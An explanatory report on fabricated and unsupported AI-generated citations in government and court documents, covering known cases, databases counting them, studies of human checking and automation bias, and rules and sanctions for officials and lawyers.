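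In India, a tax officer relied on three nonexistent court rulings when he increased the taxable income of a company, KMG Wires. The company challenged the assessment, and in October 2025 the Bombay High Court set it aside and sent the matter back for a new decision. The judges warned officers not to rely blindly on results from AI, but they did not establish how the rulings had got into the assessment. The officer had a legal deadline for completing the assessment, but the court did not connect it to the errors.

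The most recent decision in the table dates from June 2026, when the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that organisations receiving grants to prevent teen pregnancy would have to teach "body literacy". It described this as an understanding of how the body functions when healthy. The notices cited seven articles on the subject. Several grant recipients sued, and one of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, could not find five of the articles as cited. Two of those five seemed to be invented, and the other three had titles resembling those of real articles in other journals.

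In *Hennepin County v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that the studies "appear" either not to exist or not to support the claims. He called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" but did not find that anyone had used AI. A person working from poor notes could also attribute a real article to the wrong journal, though that would not explain two articles that don't exist.

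Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) overstates Judge Cooper's ruling by reporting that he found the policy to be built on nonexistent citations. Cooper ruled at an early stage, without the department's full record, and the citations were a small part of his reasoning. He granted a preliminary injunction against the policy mainly because its terms were probably too vague, and because the department had not explained its change of approach or addressed evidence against it. He might well have reached the same result if all seven articles had been real.

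Crosscheck also argues that the false citations appeared exactly where the law required evidence and the department had none. This is plausible, since the department's notice mentioned a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy. An official told to find support for a requirement that somebody has already chosen is in much the same position as the officer assessing a swimming pool that the council has already decided to close. But nobody has shown that the department chose the requirement before looking for evidence.

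### Charlotin's count of court decisions

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin leaves out allegations, except for some he includes at his discretion. He does not try to count all fake citations, and he describes the list as a work in progress.

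The database had 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and about 712 by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The latest dated figure is from Vaquill, a software vendor, which reported 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

| Date | Cases in the database | Added per day since the previous date |
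|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | 206 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.9 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 5 September 2026 | 2,022 | 5.1 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 4.6 |

Charlotin said in September that growth had levelled off. The figures fit this if it means that new cases are arriving at a steady rate while the total keeps rising. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a legal scholar's finding that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

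The database had 574 American cases for the first half of 2026 and 526 for all of 2025. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* presents this as an accelerating trend. But most of the 2025 cases came late in the year, and Charlotin told NPR, in the article that MPR News carried, that there had been very few before April 2025. Six months of 2026 could therefore exceed all of 2025 even if the monthly number had stopped rising.

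The American figures leave some doubt about the decline. The cases from 2025 and the first half of 2026 total 1,100, which is 392 fewer than the database listed in October. Few of those 392 can date from before 2025, so most must be either cases from after June or older decisions that Charlotin added late. If most are from after June, the number of American cases did not fall in the third quarter. If he adds many decisions late, the most recent quarter will always look low at first.

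Most of the decisions in the database involve people representing themselves, not officials, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate collection, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) classifies 64% of them as involving people without lawyers and 18% as involving lawyers or law firms. He stresses that an entry does not prove that anyone used AI.

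Someone fighting an eviction without a lawyer has few alternatives to a chatbot and may not know that it can invent cases, whereas the CPS has legal databases and trained staff. A steady number of court cases is therefore weak evidence that false material in government documents has levelled off too.

### What the known cases leave out

In nearly all the cases in the table, somebody outside the body that issued the document raised the error first. When an official finds and deletes a false reference before publication, nobody outside the office hears about it. The table would therefore look much the same whether internal checks caught a tenth of the false references or nine tenths.

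These incidents show that false material can get past several people in a row. A department and a Cabinet approved South Africa's AI policy, and a lawyer, junior counsel and a judge all handled the two false cases in the extradition appeals before anyone questioned them.

Most of the known errors are fabricated citations, which are easier to find than unsupported ones. Suppose official documents contained 1,000 fabricated citations and 1,000 unsupported ones, and outsiders found 10% of the first and 1% of the second. The outsiders would know of 100 fabricated citations and 10 unsupported ones, and might think that models mostly invent sources.

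The court cases suggest that something like this is happening. Legal Reader describes a LawDistrict analysis of 3,609 errors in court cases, in which 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. So people would usually find nearly half of the errors by opening a real decision. Opposing lawyers and judges have good reason to do that, but few readers of a government report have the same motive. In the teen pregnancy case, a lawyer for the other side did check the articles, and problems with real articles came to light alongside the invented ones. Chatbots may make different errors with court rulings than with scientific studies, so the proportions may differ.

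The evidence on deadlines is thinner than much of the commentary suggests. When ENISA's errors became public, the AI law researcher Chiara Gallese blamed "speed, convenience, and trust-by-default". She may be right, but nothing made public about the reports shows how much time their authors had. Public Citizen's *Hennepin County v. HHS*, a page by lawyers for the plaintiffs, points out that the health department announced its new notices and cancelled most existing grants within 72 hours. The department acted fast in public, but this doesn't show that the person who compiled the references was in a hurry.

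Even a documented deadline proves little by itself, because most government work has one. If 80% of official reports have a deadline, about 80% of those with false references will too, even if deadlines make no difference. To show an effect, somebody would have to compare rushed documents with similar ones whose authors had plenty of time. Renfer gave a rare account of being short of time, but the judge did not believe him.

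These cases can't provide an error rate. False sources made up 9% of the source list in South Africa's AI policy and 5% of the footnotes in ENISA's report, but people calculated those shares because they had already found something wrong. Charlotin told NPR he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found, and many lower courts in Britain do not publish their decisions.

Auditors could get a much better estimate by choosing documents at random and looking up every reference. If they checked 200 government reports and found false references in 10, they would estimate that about 5% of reports contain false references, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. If they only searched for titles, they would miss every citation of a real source that doesn't support the claim, so some of the other 190 reports could also contain false material.

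## Kinds of human checking and what each one catches

The errors an official catches in a draft depend on the kind of check. An auditor who only searches for titles, for example, will catch some errors and miss others.

Verification means comparing a model's claim with evidence that does not come from that model. For example, an official can verify a quotation from a court decision by opening the decision and finding the quoted sentence. Reading a passage that the model has reproduced from the decision is not verification, because the model may have altered the text. Some software displays the original page beside the answer, and that page counts as evidence.

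### Rereading, asking again and signing off

Much of what offices call checking involves no outside evidence. An official may only reread a draft to see whether it makes sense. This catches falsehoods that contradict something else on the page, such as a report dated before the law it discusses, but it misses plausible falsehoods because they fit the rest of the draft.

An experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* shows how hard it is to judge a claim without other information. Sixteen people each judged 20 claims, half of them true, and got 59% right overall, compared with 50% for guessing. The claims were unusually hard to judge because their writers had tried to fool readers, and an official who knows the field would probably do better.

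Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure adds little, because the question gives it no new evidence. GPT-3.5, an old model, judged the same claims correctly 59.5% of the time from memory, about as often as the people did. Its accuracy rose to 78% when the researchers gave it passages from Wikipedia.

Kalai and colleagues' safeguard of comparing two answers reduced errors because a changed answer is a useful warning. A match is only weak evidence that the answer is right, because a model that has stored a fact wrongly will tend to repeat the error.

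Signing off puts a responsible person's name on a document, but doesn't show what that person looked at. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) discusses RisCanvi, a system that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials confirm or change each rating, and they disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time. Yet fewer than one in five prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that officials approve ratings blindly, because most ratings could be correct ratings of low risk. But an official can confirm a rating without forming their own opinion, and the record will look the same as if they had formed one.

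### Five checks, from cheapest to most expensive

Suppose a chatbot drafts this paragraph for a council's transport officer. The town, the sources and the figures are all invented.

> Eastmere should introduce a 20 mph limit outside its schools. A 2021 study by the Ashdown Road Institute found that such limits cut injuries by 30%. The county's 2023 safety review concluded that they "will reduce speeds". In the council's 2024 survey, 64% of residents supported the limit. When the council tried it at three schools, average speeds fell by 4 mph.

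Three of the four sentences about the evidence contain a false statement, and the fourth leaves out something important.

The easiest check is whether each source exists. The officer searches for all four and finds three, but not the Ashdown study, which is a fabricated citation. Comparing the author, year and journal as well as the title helps, since a fabricated article may carry the name of a real journal. A failed search doesn't prove fabrication, because databases have gaps. This check also can't catch a false statement that has no citation.

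Next, the officer can check whether the quotation matches the source. A text search of the county's review finds "may reduce speeds" but not "will reduce speeds". This check catches altered and invented quotations, but misses false paraphrases and accurate quotations taken out of context. If Renfer had restored the missing word in his quotation from *Ohio Valley*, the quotation would have passed, even though the surrounding passage helps the other side.

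Checking whether a source supports the claim takes longer, because the officer has to read and understand the relevant part. In the survey, 64% of residents said they were worried about speeding, but no question mentioned a 20 mph limit, so the survey does not support the claim it was cited for. The sentence about the trial passes, because the council's report on the trial gives a fall of 4 mph.

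Correcting those three errors would make every sentence about the evidence accurate, but the paragraph would still mislead councillors because it omits the trial report's finding that speeds had returned to their old level within six months. Nothing in the draft points to this omission, so the officer has to read the whole report to discover it. It is even harder to notice a source that the draft never mentions.

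A checker can look for omissions by asking what assumptions a draft depends on. In the Eastmere paragraph, one assumption is that the fall in speed lasted. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested a similar prompt with 214 people doing writing tasks with AI. Before reviewing a draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan for it. This reduced overreliance more than asking what would happen if a step in the plan changed, and it did not increase mental effort. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, and asking both questions may have been no better than asking one. The experiment concerned plans and drafts in general, so it is only indirect evidence that the prompt would uncover a missing fact.

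The check that takes the most work is having someone else answer the question independently and comparing the two answers. A colleague gets the question and the council's files, but not the draft. If she concludes that the limit works only briefly unless the police enforce it, the officer has to find out why the answers differ. But she won't notice the invented study or the altered quotation, because she hasn't seen the draft. Her agreement also means much less if she asked the same chatbot.

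| Check | Catches | Misses | Found in the Eastmere draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Fabricated citations | False claims about real sources | The Ashdown study |
| Does the quotation match? | Altered and invented quotations | False paraphrases, missing context | "Will" for "may" |
| Does the source support the claim? | Unsupported citations, invented facts with a citation | Omissions | The survey result |
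| Is anything important missing? | Unfaithful summaries that leave things out | Sources the checker doesn't know about | Speeds rose again |
| Would someone working independently agree? | Wrong conclusions, whatever the cause | Errors that don't affect the answer | The same omission, if the colleague reads the report |

### Answering before seeing the advice

Few offices can have a colleague redo every piece of work. A less demanding version of this check is for officials to write down their own answer before they look at the chatbot's.

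Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time gave advice with an explanation. Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others could see it only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick decision so that people think about it.

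| When the AI was wrong | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Answer first, wait or click | 27% | 48% |
| No AI | 49% | |

The forcing designs reduced the harm from wrong advice, but people with no AI still did best on these questions. Across all questions, whether the advice was right or wrong, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing designs, 56% with immediate advice and 42% with no AI. An office that looked only at overall accuracy would see no reason to make staff stop and think.

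The 27% in this study combines three designs, and the researchers found no significant difference among them. Agudo and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the study as evidence for answering first.

Agudo and colleagues isolated the effect of answering before seeing an AI's verdict. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony in three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. In the last case, a supposed AI system gave the opposite verdict to the one the testimony suggested. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the AI's verdict, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the verdict first.

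The advantage largely disappeared once the people who had judged first saw the AI's wrong verdict. When they could confirm or change their own answer, only 43.2% gave the right one, compared with 34.2% at the same step in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Few people in either group adopted the AI's verdict (25 of the 150 in total). Another 58 gave the right answer, so the remaining 67 must have chosen "medium", the only other option. The wrong advice seems mostly to have made people unsure, including some who had already worked out the correct answer.

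An official whose own answer differs from the chatbot's should go back to the sources instead of choosing an answer in between. The official's written answer is useful mainly because it reveals the disagreement.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice also has a drawback when the advice is right. In the two cases with correct advice, 63.2% of the people who saw the advice first judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not yet seen it. Forcing people to think doesn't always work either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three such interventions failed to reduce bias from AI advice in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy mental effort.

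### Evidence and explanations

Chatbots can also explain their answers, but Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. One of their examples is a maze. If an AI's answer is just that the maze has a way out, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also highlights a path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall.

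Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not let people verify the answer, and none of these results clearly showed that it helped the team beat both the person and the AI. The team did beat both in three of the 24, but it also did so without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, presumably knowing how each experiment had turned out.

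*AI Watchdog* similarly reports that, in five studies with 731 people in total, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided.

An official can easily check a link to the exact sentence in a decision. A paragraph on why the decision applies is harder to check, because the official would have to research the law. Even if a citation is false, the claim it was meant to support may still be true.

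*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* compared people who saw only the claims, people who also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and people who instead saw an explanation ChatGPT had written from those passages. The last two groups were about equally accurate overall, at 73% and 74%. Reading the passages took 2.53 minutes per claim, while reading the explanation took 1.01. But the two groups differed greatly in accuracy on the claims ChatGPT had got wrong.

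| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. Showing people the passages as well as the explanation did not significantly help, even though they spent as long as those who had only the passages. Having ChatGPT argue both sides helped when its single explanation was wrong, but removed much of the benefit when that explanation was right.

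On average accuracy, a good enough model makes explanations look like the better choice. If *a* is the share of claims the model judges correctly, and readers behave as they did here, explanations beat passages when

0.87a + 0.35(1 − a) > 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a)

This is true whenever *a* is above about 0.70, and current models are considerably better than GPT-3.5. But people check a model's output to find its errors, and an explanation from the same model is least useful when the model is wrong.

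Even people who read the passages judged only 54% of the claims correctly when ChatGPT had got them wrong. For almost a fifth of all claims, the ten passages did not contain all the evidence needed. Officials can have the same problem if their software shows them an extract that leaves out the sentence they need.

### A second reader

A second reader should catch some of what the first one misses. Suppose each misses 40% of the errors. If they work independently and find the same errors equally hard, both will miss

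0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

or 16%. If the second reader merely trusts the first one's ticks, the two will still miss 40%.

In many hospitals, two nurses check the patient's details and the dose before giving a high-risk drug. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. That is 29% fewer errors, or one error avoided for roughly every 1,160 medications. That study's researchers doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically.

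Other evidence is mixed. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking, but cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the comparisons in that review had not defined or investigated whether staff really checked independently. A hospital audit, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, found that errors were less likely to be harmful where staff had double-checked. An audit can't establish that double-checking was the reason, because wards that double-check may differ in other ways.

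This may be partly because staff often don't do the check properly. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid drugs, staff typically performed one of the seven steps in the double-check. They still typically handled six of the eight planted errors and hazards correctly, so they weren't careless about everything. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded workplaces and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles. Nurses also skip the check when they think the risk is low. According to the review, a record of a completed check doesn't mean that the second nurse checked independently.

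Nurses' error rates don't apply to officials, because a nurse checks a short list of details against a label and a wristband, while an official may have to read a 90-page report. But officials probably share the problem that a second check may not be independent of the first. For example, junior counsel repeated the Crown Prosecution Service's false cases after a colleague had filed them. A second reader can also make the first less careful, since each may expect the other to find the errors, which the *Oncology nurses* paper calls diffusing responsibility.

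An office can reduce the problem by giving the second reader the sources and a specific question, but not the first reader's notes. Asking "Does page 14 of the survey show that residents support the limit?" is more likely to get someone to open the survey than asking "Can you look this over?"

### Checking a sample

Someone who can't check every reference might check a few at random. South Africa's draft AI policy had at least six fictitious sources out of 67. Taking six as the true number, the chance that ten random references are all real is

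(57/67) × (56/66) × (55/65) × (54/64) × (53/63) × (52/62) ≈ 0.36

Each factor is the chance that one more of the false references is among the 57 the reviewer didn't check. So a reviewer who looks up ten references will find at least one false one about 64% of the time.

| References checked | Chance of finding a false one if 6 of 67 are false | If only 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 7% |
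| 10 | 64% | 15% |
| 20 | 89% | 30% |
| 26 | 95% | 39% |
| 67 | 100% | 100% |

A checker can therefore reject a document based on a sample of its references, but can't clear it that way. One fabricated study is enough reason to send the whole list back, because whatever produced it may have produced others. Finding ten real references is much weaker evidence, because even if 16 of the 67 were false, almost a quarter of the list, a random sample of ten would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

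These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every false reference in the sample. Searching for titles is not enough if some citations point to real sources that do not support the claims made.

### Choosing what to check

A random sample is as likely to include a reference from the background section as the one that justifies the budget. Suppose five of the 67 references support the policy's main recommendation, and one of those five is false. A reviewer who checks ten references at random has a 15% chance of reaching the false one. If the reviewer checks those five first, they will reach it and still have time for five others.

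When time is limited, it is usually better to start with the claims on which the decision depends, but this can miss signs of a wider problem. South Africa's white paper on immigration had about 100 fabricated references in a list that the text never cited. A reviewer following the main argument would have had no reason to check them, but with so many fakes in the list, almost any random sample would have exposed the problem. A sensible compromise is to check every claim that matters to the decision and a few of the others at random.

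Software can also direct people to the most doubtful claims. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that ranks parts of a chatbot's answer by how likely they are to be unsupported, explains what might be wrong with each, and suggests how to check it. In the study, 18 people aged 18 to 26 each prepared two long answers for an imaginary teammate and could check only five items in each. They used U-Lens for one answer, and for the other they saw a label of low, medium or high support on every sentence.

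| Average per person | U-Lens | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
| Checks spent on text that had no error | 0.13 of 5 | 1.75 of 5 |
| Correct judgments | 72.5% | 62.5% |

The differences in time and wasted checks were statistically significant, but the difference in correct judgments was not. The evidence that U-Lens helped people find the right sentences is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helped them decide whether those sentences were true. People using U-Lens still got more than a quarter of their judgments wrong.

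The averages also look odd for 18 people. An average of 1.75 wasted checks would mean 31.5 checks in total, which is impossible. The figures fit 16 people, so two may be missing from the analysis.

Ranking may also lead readers to miss errors in unmarked sentences. One participant said of such errors, "there is no way I would verify that sentence", and another read the unmarked text less carefully. U-Lens needs the model's internal probabilities, which an office may not be able to get from a commercial chatbot.

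The ranking also reflects only how doubtful a claim is, so an official still has to weigh what an error would cost.

### Citation software and second models

Computers are good at the simplest checks. A program can search databases for 67 titles in the time a person takes to look up one. It can also search a document for the exact words of a quotation. Both searches raise false alarms. Naser's strict matching counted some real references as hallucinated, and a quotation search can fail because of a line break or a badly scanned page. A person should look at each failed match before deleting anything.

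Passing these checks proves only that a source exists or contains certain words. A search for the title of the residents' survey in Eastmere would find it, and the link in the citation would open.

A second language model can also read the source and judge whether it supports the claim. GPT-3.5 did something similar in the Wikipedia experiment. It judged 80% of the claims correctly when the ten passages contained all the necessary evidence, and 68% when they did not. Current models would probably do better, but their accuracy will still depend on whether they have the right pages.

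Models acting as judges also have biases. Dalerci and colleagues note that researchers have found that the order of answers affects a model's judgments, and that models favor longer answers and their own output. This bias toward their own output is a reason to check a draft with a different model from the one that wrote it. Even models from different companies may share errors if they learned from much of the same text.

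A second model is most useful for deciding where a person should look. Take a report with 60 claims, three of them false, and a checking model that flags 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. On average it will flag

3 × 0.8 + 57 × 0.1 = 8.1

claims. A person who checks those eight properly will find 2.4 of the three false ones for about an eighth of the work. The other 0.6 will remain among 52 claims that now look as if something has checked them. These rates are invented, and an office would have to test its own tool to know the real ones.

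A person still has to judge whether a source supports a claim, partly because support is often a matter of degree. A trial at three schools may be enough to justify a longer trial but not a permanent rule across the town. To judge that, an official has to know what the council intends to do and how much harm a mistake would cause. The official also has to be able to defend the decision afterwards, and a program's verdict alone isn't enough for that.

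### With one hour left

In the U-Lens experiment, people took 22.3 minutes to read an answer, make five checks and write a short note, a rate of about 13 checks an hour. Without the tool, it was about ten. An official with an hour left and 20 references therefore can't check them all thoroughly, but can still do a good deal:

1. Spend five minutes marking the claims on which the decision depends, and cut anything the document doesn't need.
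2. Search for every remaining source, at about a minute each, and delete the ones that don't exist.
3. Compare the quotations with the originals, which takes about ten minutes for five of them.
4. Open the sources for the three most important claims, at six minutes each.
5. Use the last few minutes to cut or mark what remains unchecked.

Cutting is the fastest way to deal with a claim that nobody can check in time. Every six references the official removes in the first few minutes free enough time to check one important claim properly.

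Deleting a doubtful citation but keeping the claim is worse than leaving both, unless the official has other evidence for the claim. The claim is no better supported, and the next reader loses a clue that it might be false. Deleting the claim as well makes the document more one-sided if it was the only claim that counted against the recommendation.

Some claims are too important to cut. If the recommendation depends on a study that the official can't find, the honest choices are to ask for more time, change the recommendation or say plainly that nobody has verified the study. A note listing what the official has and hasn't checked also lets the next reader start with the unchecked claims.

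All this checking uses up time that the chatbot saved. Suppose a report has 20 references and five quotations, and the chatbot cuts the drafting time from eight hours to one. The times below are rough guesses.

| Check | Time needed | Saving left from the original 7 hours |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 sources exist | 20 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| All 5 quotations match | 10 minutes | 6 hours 30 minutes |
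| All 20 sources support the claims | 2 hours | 4 hours 30 minutes |
| Nothing important is missing from the 5 main sources | 2 hours 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| A colleague independently reaches the same answer | 4 hours | None (2 hours lost) |

On these figures, an official can do the first three checks in full and keep more than half of the time the chatbot saved. Looking for omissions uses up most of the rest, because it means reading the main sources from beginning to end. Someone who had written the report without a chatbot would probably have read them already.

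## Rules that make officials responsible for checking

Rules on AI in government mostly leave checking to whoever uses the tool or signs the document, and they seldom set aside time for it.

### Guidance for staff

Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence*, first published in 2023, makes federal institutions responsible for the content these tools generate, including its accuracy. Under Australia's first guidance on public chatbots, also from 2023, staff should be able to explain, justify and take ownership of their advice and decisions. Britain's *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages", which includes having a person validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced.

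In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI, roughly meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Using AI to compile a policy report's reference list would therefore not normally count. The memorandum leaves agencies to write their own policies on generative AI.

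These documents make someone responsible for accuracy but do not specify how thorough a check must be. An official could think she has complied whether she has read every source or only searched for its title.

Renfer's former office now has a more precise rule. The US Attorney told staff in a memo to personally verify each "quote or proposition" in a valid source, so the rule covers unsupported citations as well as invented quotations. According to *More Than a Fine*, an article by the law firm Klemchuk, every lawyer in the office also had to complete two professional conduct courses by the end of March 2026.

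iAfrica reports that South Africa's communications minister responded to the false sources in the draft AI policy by promising "consequence management" for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance. The promise covers punishment but not how the next draft will be checked.

Record-keeping rules can help investigators. The US National Archives expects agencies to keep records of their AI use and its results when they rely on them in official business, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. Such a record might have settled whether Renfer asked the tool for a draft or only for a list of issues.

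### Courts, professions and contracts

In American federal civil cases, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts. The committee that revised the rule in 1983 noted that what is reasonable may depend on how much time the signer had. A lack of time might excuse a lawyer who could not confirm a disputed fact before an emergency hearing, but it is a poor excuse for quoting a case without opening it, since opening a case takes minutes.

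The High Court of England and Wales held in *Ayinde* (2025) that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. The judges listed penalties ranging from public admonition to referral to the police. They also called on managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures.

California lets lawyers draft with AI but makes them responsible for verifying everything they file, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Attorneys used AI to write court filings, cited fake legal decisions*. Some American judges also require lawyers to disclose their use of AI.

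Government lawyers have no general exemption from these professional rules. The McDade Amendment, a 1998 federal law, requires Justice Department lawyers to follow state ethics rules "to the same extent and in the same manner" as other lawyers in the state (Campaign Legal Center, 2026). In March 2026 the department proposed a process for the Attorney General to intervene in state disciplinary cases against its lawyers. The Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group, argues that this would undermine the oversight Congress set up.

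Contracts can extend similar duties to consultants. After the false citations in Deloitte's report for Newfoundland and Labrador, the Canadian government changed its standard request for proposals. Bidders must now disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning", and the government may assess the risks at any point before or after awarding the contract, according to iAfrica. An official can use the disclosure to see which parts of a report need more attention, but somebody still has to open the sources. A contract could also require the consultant to deliver a copy of each source.

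### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, applies to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. It requires providers, mainly the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

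The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. It doesn't require caseworkers to check every answer, or providers to prove that awareness leads to more checking, so a provider might try to comply by adding a warning to the screen. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how hard this requirement is to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Deadlines and caseloads are part of that context, and a software company controls neither. Article 26 partly fills the gap by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to give their overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not specify how much time overseers must have for checking.

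Article 14 requires a second person only when a system identifies somebody remotely from biometric data, such as a face. At least two competent people must then separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

Most ordinary drafting falls outside Article 14. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued in May, lists practical examples for welfare offices in *Essential Services* and for courts in *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

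| What the AI system is for | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Answering a caseworker's legal questions about a particular benefit application | Yes |
| Answering factual questions about the applicant, such as their age | No, exempt |
| Summarising medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits | No, exempt |
| Drafting the reasoning of a court judgment | Yes |
| Improving the style of a judgment that a judge has written | No, exempt |
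| Drafting a press release about a judgment | No, outside the category |

A policy paper or a consultant's report would not normally belong in either category. A government lawyer's brief would also normally fall outside them, because the category for courts covers tools that assist judges. A caseworker's use of an ordinary chatbot for a legal question is harder to classify, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose.

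The Commission exempts tools that summarise medical reports partly because the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But she may read only the summary, and because the tool is exempt, its maker has no duty under Article 14 to help her notice what the summary leaves out.

The duties for the listed uses, including benefits and courts, begin on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, begin on 2 August 2028. Article 14 therefore does not yet bind anyone in late 2026. These dates take account of the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act.

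Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, they don't need the label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. An agency can therefore publish an AI-written report without a label if somebody has reviewed it and the agency takes editorial responsibility, so the quality of that review matters.

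The European Commission treats the organisation as the one using the system under the Act, not the employee who typed the prompt. The same applies when a contractor does the work on the organisation's behalf and under its control.

### Why the signer should answer for errors

The person who signs a document can open its sources, delete a doubtful claim or refuse to sign. Members of the public usually see the document only after it has taken effect, and many could not check it anyway. If no particular person is responsible for checking, the drafter and the manager can each assume that the other does it.

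Sanctions also make the official bear more of the damage from a skipped check. By the earlier rule, if 2% of claims are false and a six-minute check reveals 90% of the false ones, the check is worth the official's time if an uncaught false claim would do them harm equal to more than about five and a half hours of work on average. If the penalty is a lost job, worth perhaps 1,700 hours of work, the official should check even when only one uncaught false claim in 300 would lead to it. A milder penalty also works if it is more likely. Two weeks of extra work, at 40 hours a week, would be enough if about one uncaught false claim in 14 led to it. An office could get close to that rate by auditing a random tenth of its documents.

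The calculation assumes that officials know these odds, and most of them probably don't. A lawyer who has filed fifty briefs without trouble may think the chance of being caught is zero.

### What sanctions have followed

Sanctions for private lawyers give some idea of what officials could face:

| Who | After the errors came to light | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Two immigration lawyers, Ninth Circuit | Denied that AI might be responsible | $2,500 fine each and six months' suspension from that court |
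| A Beverly Hills lawyer | Blamed handwritten notes | 30-day suspension and a year's probation |
| A Cleveland lawyer | Dishonest about four invented cases | Indefinite suspension, partly for other violations |
| A patent lawyer | Corrected the errors within a day | Public reprimand |

Courts seem to punish lying about the errors more severely than making them. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disciplined the immigration lawyers partly because they were not candid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *O.C. immigration attorneys suspended for filing briefs filled with AI-hallucinated errors* (2026). The judges advised lawyers to read everything they cite and to disclose hallucinations quickly. The Cleveland lawyer's offences also included neglecting clients, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), so it is unclear how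 much of her suspension was for the citations.

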